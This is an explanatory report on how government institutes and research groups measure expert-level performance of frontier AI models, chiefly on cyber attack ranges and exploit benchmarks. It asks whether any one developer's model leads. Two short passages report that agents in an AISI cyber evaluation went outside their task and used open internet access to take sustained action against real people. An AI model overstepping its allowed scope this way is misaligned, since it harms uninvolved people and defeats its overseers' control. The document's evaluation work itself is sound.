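# Measuring expert-level task performance of frontier AI models, and whether one developer's model stands alone

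## Expert-level tests of AI models and the bodies that run them

Expert-level tests give an AI model tasks that would otherwise need an experienced professional, and measure how often it succeeds. Government institutes and independent research groups run them in software engineering, science, mathematics and other fields. Much of the public evidence from 2026 comes from cyber security, where testers build a computer system and direct the model to break into it.

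In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a model that the American developer Anthropic had announced that month. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. That result alone did not show whether Anthropic had made a breakthrough of its own or had been first to reach a level its competitors were also approaching. AISI thought it likely that developers would build more models with these capabilities.

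Eight months later, a different company was in the lead. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security controls than the one in the April test, and its builders had not deliberately included a way to break in.

### Models, agents and scores

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The model itself only produces output, mostly text. To let it attack a network or repair a program, evaluators place it inside a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results, keeps a memory of earlier steps and repeats the cycle. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Scores measure the agent as a whole, so a better scaffold can raise the score even when the model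 is unchanged.

Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, and this cap, called the token budget, affects the result. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task for one series of measurements to compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understated what recent models could do. In its network simulations, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

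An attempt is one run of a model on one task, from a fresh start to success, failure or the end of the budget. The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks in a set. If a model makes five attempts at each of three tasks and succeeds five times, three times and once, its rates on the tasks are 100%, 60% and 20%, and its pass rate on the set is 60%. A model that succeeded three times in five on every task would have the same pass rate but quite different abilities. AISI's 73% pass rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, the hardest tier in its suite of security puzzles, is based on five attempts per task.

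Models also differ in who holds their weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls and offers access through a service, so it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them privately and alter them. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a determined user can train the safeguards away.

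### Who runs the tests

AISI, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the risks of advanced AI. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its research covers cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, AI's influence on people's views, and whether AI systems can conduct AI research or copy themselves without human help. Developers give it access to leading models, which it tests before and after release. It has announced voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft.

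A missing score can have more to do with the evaluator than the model. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most work only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

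The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before public release, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's 2024 arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in revised form. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so scores from those tests measure what a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

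CAISI can test open-weight models without such an agreement, and it has assessed several from Chinese developers. In November 2025 it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber security, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. CAISI often expresses its findings as dates. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

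METR is a research non-profit best known for measuring AI models' time horizons in software engineering. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a stated probability. Developers share some of the models and information that METR works with. AISI calculated from METR's results that time horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own February estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Because two groups using different tasks found a similar pace, it is less likely that either trend is a quirk of one task set.

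Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does much of its comparative work with scores that others have published. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, into a single index, using scores from sources including developers' reports, public leaderboards and AISI's charts. The index covers far more tasks than any single test, but any agreement with AISI's results is partly due to its use of AISI's data.

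Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs the same tests on many developers' models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The index measures general ability, including reasoning and coding, but not offensive cyber work. The company can test most models through the services that paying customers use, so it can cover many developers quickly, though it mostly tests models with their safeguards in place.

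Government institutes also coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed after a meeting in San Diego, where the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable, and elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Any comparison between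 developers depends on these details, because a model that received more effort or a larger budget may look better than an equally capable one.

### What "model-specific" can mean

A capability is model-specific if one developer's model has it and other frontier models from about the same time do not. People arguing about Mythos Preview have used this idea to make at least three claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

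A single success by another developer's model refutes the strongest claim, that only one model can do the task at all. This happened within weeks for the simulated company network, where AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By August a Chinese model had also completed it, in 1 of 10 attempts. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described solutions as "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

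Evidence that only one developer's models have an ability is harder to obtain, because it consists of other models' failures. A rival may have failed because its token budget was too small or its scaffold too crude. It may also have failed by chance, since a model with a 10% success rate will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Models that have not been tested cannot be counted as failures. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team tested three OpenAI models, and no others, on the hardest network. AISI said it expected to test frontier models from other labs. Until it does, the December result cannot support the claim that only OpenAI's models have this ability.

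A more modest claim is that one developer leads for some months. The lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that performs as well. A lag of half a year on several tests would be good evidence of a lead. Rival models released a few weeks apart, with scores too close for the tests to separate, would be evidence against one.

Comparisons between models can depend on which version was tested. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in its training. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic supplied to partners in April was much stronger. Some of the people who disputed Anthropic's lead were describing the weaker checkpoint. Epoch AI placed the April version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90%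 confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. These figures measure each model's distance from the trend, not the gap between competitors, and the interval for Mythos Preview is wide enough to allow either a slight lead or a very large one.

The remaining claim is that a model is much better at one kind of work than its general ability would suggest. An overall score cannot settle this. The claim would be supported if rankings changed with the kind of task, and it would fail if the same model led by a similar margin on every kind. Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview had a clear advantage in writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws was less certain. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one low-severity flaw and four false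 alarms from it. But the best models already scored near the maximum on every test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knew of, so the evidence is thin and a real advantage could have gone unmeasured.

A strength that several developers' models share is not specific to one model, even if it is out of line with their other abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded, described the spring of 2026 roughly this way in *The AI Security Landscape*. The Forum said that frontier capabilities "remain on trend" but credited both Mythos and GPT-5.5 with extraordinary performance on cyber tasks. It represents companies with a stake in this, but its description is compatible with Epoch AI's numbers, in which both models are ahead of the trend specifically in cyber ability.

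### Why the answer matters

Developers have responded to strong cyber results by limiting access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, along with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. Days later the company gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of another model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has argued that such models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities "before attackers do".

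Restricting one model protects people only while attackers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. If several closed-weight developers reach the same level, the protection is about as strong as the loosest access policy among them. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, access policies no longer contain the ability. Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios reported that many have met high refusal rates when they asked frontier models for help. This harm is easier to justify if the restricted model is months ahead of anything an attacker can download.

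AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that this lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to act before anyone can download a model of equal ability. With a lag this short, a two-month measurement error is a large part of that time. AISI also warned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

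Intelligence agencies have been working with similar timescales. In June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US said of AI's effect on cyber security that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to models without permission, so people can get around restrictions on a model even when no rival has caught up with it. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under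 attack were new, which suggests that these attacks did not need the best models.

The NCSC's warning after the December test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), was addressed to every organisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC said organisations should reassess their resilience now. AISI had not yet published a result on the test network for any developer other than OpenAI.

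## How a task comes to be called expert-level

Evaluators have no common standard for what makes a task expert-level. Some estimate how much experience a person would need to do it, while others measure how long professionals take. Others give specialists the same questions as the model, or ask professionals whether a model's finished work is as good as a colleague's. AISI uses both experience estimates and timings to rate its narrow cyber tasks, the self-contained security puzzles used to measure Mythos Preview's 73% pass rate.

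### AISI's four tiers

The puzzles cover finding and exploiting flaws in software, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography. AISI had 96 puzzles by July 2026 and uses a subset of 70 to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides the subset as follows.

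| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cyber security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI's example of a technical non-expert is a data analyst. The expert tier has only eight tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the tier's pass rate. The suite's size also varies between AISI publications, so two AISI percentages may come from slightly different sets of tasks. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper on token budgets, used 71 puzzles.

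The tiers rest on judgement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) said they reflect the skill and experience a person would need to complete the task. It described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year's experience, whereas the July 2026 figure is one to three years. The threshold for expert tasks was ten years on both dates. To confirm such a threshold, an evaluator would have to give the same tasks to people from every band and check that those with twelve years' experience usually succeed where those with six usually fail. Even then, years of work are a rough guide to skill, since someone can spend a decade in network defence without ever reverse-engineering a program.

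In a typical puzzle, the model connects to a vulnerable server on which the testers have hidden a string of text called the flag. It has to find a weakness, exploit it and return the string. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's cyber tests, that this makes grading easy, because a program only has to check whether the strings match. The check is the same for every model, but it doesn't test how the model found the flag. A model that happens to find it by an unintended route gets the same mark as one that solves the puzzle as its designer expected.

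AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether a puzzle belongs in the top tier. But when puzzles are public, their solutions may end up in a model's training data, because security enthusiasts who solve such puzzles in competitions often post their answers. Ghanem said AISI had commissioned its own puzzles even before it adapted public ones, partly because it had a clearer idea than competition organisers of the risks it wanted to test. The public puzzles already came with a record of how hundreds of people had fared, whereas AISI had to find people to attempt its private ones.

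### Timing people on the same tasks

AISI also rates each puzzle in the suite by how long a cyber security expert would take to solve it, but it has timed experts on only a little over a third of the puzzles. The other times are experts' estimates, which may be too high or too low.

The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI has few timings for any of them. These tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models. If an expert guesses twelve hours for a puzzle that would take six, every model that solves it will seem more capable than it is.

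Timing one expert is also an unreliable way to measure a task's difficulty, because another expert might be much faster or slower. Someone who has seen a similar flaw before may recognise it in minutes, while an equally experienced colleague may spend an afternoon on it. Several timings per task would show how much experts vary, but with only one or two, an evaluator cannot tell whether the task was hard or the expert was slow.

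Tasks can also rank differently by the experience they require than by the time they take. A puzzle that depends on an obscure property of a cipher might belong in a high tier because only the right specialist could solve it, even if that person needed just half an hour. A puzzle that involves searching through thousands of files might take all day but belong in a low tier. "Expert-level" in AISI's results refers to the tiers, so an expert-level task is not necessarily long.

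There is some evidence that human time is a useful measure for models too, at least for puzzles and software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 78 of AISI's puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR. Tokens rose with human time according to a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes a model about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

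Individual tasks varied a good deal around that trend, however, and the comparison could include only tasks that at least one model had solved. A task that takes a person ten minutes but that no model has solved would be left out. The trend is therefore better evidence of what a successful run costs than of how likely a model is to succeed.

### The Last Ones

AISI acknowledges that even its expert-level puzzles test particular skills in isolation. In a real attack, intruders have to combine those skills, often over days or weeks, and decide for themselves what to try next. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that models commonly handle individual tasks well but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

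AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure this. The range simulates a company network of about 20 computers, divided into 4 subnets. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to McFadyen and colleagues, this involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details, reverse engineering software and moving from one machine to another. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them all, eight hours more than for its longest puzzle.

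A network like this takes much more effort to build than a puzzle. Ghanem, speaking about AISI's ranges in general, said that most existing puzzles run on a handful of Linux containers, which are lightweight isolated environments that can all reach one another. AISI instead used full virtual machines, which can run different operating systems, and put firewalls between parts of the network. The clues also have to fit together. For example, a document on one machine might show how another part of the network is arranged. Such links are hard to create with software that assembles ranges automatically from stock parts.

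AISI reports both how often a model completes the attack and how many steps it reaches. In the April 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but completed 16 steps on average. Counting only completions would have given it the same score as a model that failed at the first step. Before any model had finished, AISI could see from the step counts that one was getting halfway and that a successor might finish.

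Step counts can also show that a model failed for an unexpected reason. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part.

However, one step may take an expert a few minutes and the next several hours, so a model that reaches step 16 has not necessarily done half the work. The step count also doesn't show why a model stopped. AISI points out that the model may lack the security skill for the next step, or may have the skill but lose track of a long plan. Someone has to read the record of the run to find out which. Ghanem said that AISI could also use automatic graders to summarise where models get stuck, which helps when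 there are hundreds or thousands of runs.

The range is easier to attack than many real networks. It has no staff or software working to stop the intruder, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. It also contains an intentional attack path, so an attacker can be sure one exists. An expert might need 20 hours for the simulated attack and far longer for a real one against a company that was watching for intruders.

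### ExploitBench

Outsiders can inspect *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) much more closely, because its code and test environments are public. It is built around 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome and several other browsers. V8 has unusually strong protections, and the tests leave them switched on. Google has offered $10,000 for each of these flaws to the first researcher to submit a working exploit, which is outside evidence that the work is difficult.

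The model receives a short description of the flaw, V8's source code and the patch that fixed it, and has to write an exploit for the unpatched version. It does not have to find the flaw, so the benchmark measures only one of the two abilities that Epoch AI separated when it assessed Mythos Preview.

Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities on five levels. At the lowest level, the model's code only has to reach the faulty part of V8, which mostly requires reading the patch. At the second, it has to trigger the flaw, so that the unpatched version crashes or otherwise behaves differently from the patched one. At the third, the model has to use the flaw to gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from such flaws. At the fourth, it has to read and write memory outside the sandbox. At the top level, it has to take control of the program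 and run code of its own choosing.

A program checks each capability, with no human or AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader places a random number at some address and checks whether the exploit returns it. The exploit must pass this test three times with different random values, so an answer copied from an earlier run will fail. For the highest level, the exploit must rename the program's main thread to a random string, which ordinary website code cannot do.

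This grading is stricter than that of some earlier benchmarks. CyberGym, which covers 1,507 vulnerabilities, mainly counts an attempt as successful if it makes the program crash. Running code is more serious than causing a crash because it may let an attacker take over the computer. In Lee and Brumley's main test, all nine models reached the faulty code in at least 38 of the 41 cases, but only Mythos Preview ran its own code, which it did in 18.

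Partial credit makes the overall percentage harder to interpret. When UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, the model scored 32% without achieving full code execution on any flaw, so the score is not the share of flaws it could exploit. Flag puzzles avoid this confusion because they are scored pass or fail, but they give no credit to a model that nearly succeeds.

### Using specialists as the standard

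In biology and chemistry, AISI counts a model as expert-level if it matches the average score of specialists who answered the same questions. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject, on topics such as experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. It reports that the specialists, who had relevant doctorates or equivalent professional experience, averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

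This method measures what specialists can do instead of guessing, but the result depends on which specialists took part and what they were asked. A virologist may know little about plant genetics, so a broad set of questions can favour a model with wide but shallower knowledge over people with deep knowledge of one area. The human scores are also low, so a model can beat them by a wide margin and still get many questions wrong. AISI has reported models up to 60% above its expert baseline, but 60% above a score of 38% is only about 61%.

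Open-ended answers are harder to mark than flags. AISI uses AI models as judges for at least some of these questions, and says that checking their reliability is still a major part of its work. For laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment, it uses a ten-point scale on which a score below five means that an essential component is missing. Its researchers then carried out a selection of the protocols in a laboratory to see whether the scores matched what was feasible. This is a more direct check than asking another model, but it is slow.

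OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, designed the tasks from their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or design. The 1,320 tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks. Reviewers checked each task at least three times, and five times on average, which helped remove unrealistic ones.

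For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work as better than the human's or equally good. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original test, at 47.6%. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%, with the excess depending on how often graders call a tie.

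Two professional graders reached the same verdict only 71% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence, and only an average over many tasks means much. The comparisons were also not fully blind. Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name, so graders familiar with the models could sometimes have guessed which model they were grading. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but a competitor's model came first, which is some reassurance that OpenAI did not tilt the test towards its own.

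A model can lose a comparison in GDPval for reasons other than a lack of expertise. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and its win rate rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work more carefully. Graders can reasonably consider presentation, since it is part of a professional's job. But a verdict that also reflects the layout of a spreadsheet is a weaker measure of whether the model understands tax law.

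Expert grading is expensive, so evaluators have tried using AI models instead. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy that AI systems use to produce valuable work, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its grader. It agreed with experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. This is similar to the agreement among OpenAI's experts, but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

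Unlike a set of puzzles, GDPval has no fixed maximum, because it compares a model's work with a professional's. Evaluators have to write harder puzzles once a model solves them all, but they can extend GDPval by replacing the professional's work with a stronger model's. The score would then no longer measure how models compare with human experts.

### When hard for people is not hard for models

All of these methods use people to decide what is difficult, but models have different strengths from people. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time, and easily complete others that people find hard. A model can process a large program in a few seconds and has been trained on far more code than any engineer has read, which makes some expert work routine for it. These advantages do not help much with keeping track of a situation that changes over several hours.

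Even among models, the order of difficulty of tasks varies. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, although they did better overall. In ExploitBench, most models got further with flaws in WebAssembly, a compact code format for websites, than with flaws in the compiler that translates JavaScript as it runs, but Mythos Preview could exploit both kinds. Lee and Brumley concluded that the kind of flaw matters much less once a model can do the later stages reliably. So a task may be hard for one generation of models because of a specific weakness, and stop being hard when developers fix it.

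A model that passes a task in the expert tier has not shown that it can do everything a person with ten years' experience can. If a person solves a hard reverse-engineering puzzle, an employer can reasonably assume that they can also do the easier parts of the job, because people usually learn those first. That assumption is much less safe for a model, so the model has to be tested on the easier parts too.

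The tests leave out much of what experts do. In Ghanem's account, security puzzles rarely contain convincing false leads, require much exploration or include monitoring that could catch the attacker. They also omit a lot of tedious work, because competition players would not enjoy it. Ghanem considered this a serious omission, since a model may save a person the most effort on the dull parts of an attack. GDPval gives the model all the necessary background in the request, and it excludes tasks that require talking to colleagues, using specialised private software or relying on knowledge that nobody has written down. Models performed worse on GDPval tasks when the requests included less background.

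Most of these omissions make a test easier than the job, so they tend to make models look better than they would be at work. One exception is that a model cannot ask anyone to clarify an ambiguous request in GDPval, though it could in a real company.

A task can also remain in the expert tier after it has stopped being a barrier to beginners, because the tiers describe what a person would need without AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that security puzzles may be approaching saturation and recommends tests with active defenders. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) likewise describes several companies building tests of more realistic attacks, and quotes Stanford University's warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

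Irregular has tried to rate difficulty without relying on a person's years of experience. Its *Introducing SOLVE* presents a system, which the company had already been using internally, for scoring how hard it is to find and exploit flaws. *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the system to whole attacks, scoring different abilities separately and indicating where most of the difficulty lies. This could reveal that a long attack consists of thirty easy steps and two very hard ones, which a total time of 20 hours would not show. The scores still depend on human judgement because people choose what counts as difficult.

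### Why evaluators still measure people

AISI keeps its human timings, despite their faults, because it considers them more objective than the alternatives. People can agree on how long someone took to finish a task even if they disagree about whether it needs seven years' experience or twelve. Timings also help with planning, because longer tasks generally need more tokens. An evaluator can use the human time to judge whether a model has failed or only run out of tokens.

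Evaluators can rank tasks without human data by counting how many models solve each one, and that ranking is enough to compare models with one another. But it doesn't show what kind of person could carry out an attack without AI, which a government also wants to know so that it can estimate how many more people might be able to do it with AI.

To measure directly how much access to AI helps attackers with less than expert skill, researchers have to study people and models together. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned RAND to run for this purpose, in which 157 people attempted cyber security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A model's own pass rate is a poor substitute for such a trial, because a beginner using the model may fail to ask the right questions or to recognise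 a wrong answer.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, particularly for long tasks. Timing one experienced specialist on AISI's longest puzzle takes more than a working day, and timing one on The Last Ones would take about half a week. Such specialists are also in demand elsewhere. Ghanem suspected that few good cyber ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, and thought that was probably the right use of their time.

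## How a model is set up and run on the tasks

Before a model attempts a task, the evaluator has to obtain a version of the model, decide which safeguards to leave on, give it tools and limit how long it may work. Each choice can change the score, so two evaluators can publish different pass rates for the same model on the same tasks even if neither made a mistake.

### Access and checkpoints

An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed-weight model before release. The developer chooses a checkpoint and lets the evaluator send requests to it. If training continues afterwards, the evaluator will have scored a model that customers may never use.

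Mythos Preview is the clearest example. The first checkpoint that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 of its 32 steps, and never completed Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could partly be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed a range that the earlier one never had. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its assessment of what frontier models can do, even without a new release.

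This affects comparisons between developers. GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview and fewer than the second.

Evaluators who run a downloaded open-weight model themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, can introduce errors. For example, many operators save memory by storing a model's parameters at lower precision, which can make the model worse. CAISI ran a reduced-precision version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve the same version to its own users. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a set of science questions and a mathematics test. CAISI (2026) made a similar check when it tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

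*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends such checks because the same model can have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it. Hosting can also limit which tests are possible. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights, and ran only some of their cyber tests because of how it was hosted.

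### Safeguards on or off

Closed-weight models usually have two layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. A developer can switch off the system-level safeguards for a trusted tester without altering the model.

CAISI tested the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer off but the refusal training intact. AISI also had developers' cyber classifiers switched off, to measure the most a model could do (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). With the classifiers on, a blocked request would count as a failure, so the pass rate would partly measure what the developer permits.

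CAISI tested open-weight models without outer safeguards, since someone running a downloaded copy would not have to add any. For its capability tests, evaluators also switched off the American models' outer safeguards but left their refusal training in place. The open-weight models had their refusal training too, so the comparison was more even than it may seem.

The testing is still somewhat unfair to open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training and CAISI did not test altered copies. This probably had little effect on recent cyber scores. GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate CAISI test of exploit development that allowed up to 300 turns per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's puzzles, mainly those on reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by retrying the refused tasks.

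A score measured without the outer safeguards is the right one for comparing the capability of two developers' models. It is less useful for estimating what an ordinary attacker could do. That requires comparing closed models with all their safeguards on to open models with their refusal training removed, and the open models would probably compare more favorably than they do in the published tests.

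Until July 2026 AISI also gave agents open internet access in this kind of range testing, so they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. After agents used that access to target real people, AISI began building finer network controls into its ranges and decided to make evaluators justify internet access each time. A model that cannot fetch a tool or look up a manual may do worse, so range results from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

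### Scaffolds and elicitation

Both institutes use simple ReAct ("reason and act") scaffolds, in which the model writes out some reasoning before each command. CAISI uses the version built into Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. On The Last Ones, AISI's agent also has Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools.

A long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues used a scaffold that handled this by compaction. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part, and the summary replaced it. A model needs something like this to use tens of millions of tokens on one attempt. But compaction can lower a score, for instance if the summary leaves out a password that the model found hours earlier and needs again.

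Evaluators also decide whether a model may submit more than one answer, and whether to tell it that an answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Letting models resubmit raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but much less so for a scientist working on an open question.

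Even the wording of an instruction can affect scores. On its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. On each of those tests, less than four percentage points separated the best and worst of the five models in CAISI's results, so the choice of prompt could have affected scores more than the choice of model.

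During elicitation, an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may fit it to the particular questions in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to experiment on a handful of tasks, tune on another 70 to 80%, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. It calls these proportions a rule of thumb, and they are hard to apply to small sets such as AISI's eight expert-level tasks, where a 25% share would be two tasks.

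### How large a budget to allow

AISI has used different token budgets depending on the difficulty of the task and the purpose of the test. Its April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview used the following budgets.

| Test | Token budget per attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in the two lower tiers | 2.5 million | 5 per task; 10 for models older than GPT-5 |
| Puzzles in the practitioner and expert tiers | 50 million | 5 per task |
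| The Last Ones | 100 million | 10 for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; 5 for several older models |

AISI capped puzzles in every tier at 2.5 million tokens when it estimated time horizons and when it compared open and closed models in July. Mythos Preview's 73% pass rate on expert-level tasks came from attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens, twenty times as large. Comparing that rate with an open-weight model's expert-tier result from July would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two models.

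Budgets are even harder to compare across evaluators, because evaluators count tokens differently. AISI counts every token the model reads or writes, including the earlier work that an agent rereads at every turn. CAISI uses weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 300,000 are new. AISI would count 10.2 million tokens, while CAISI would count 469,000 (200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000). CAISI's budget of 1 million weighted tokens for security puzzles may therefore allow more work than AISI's cap of 2.5 million.

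### Two studies of larger budgets

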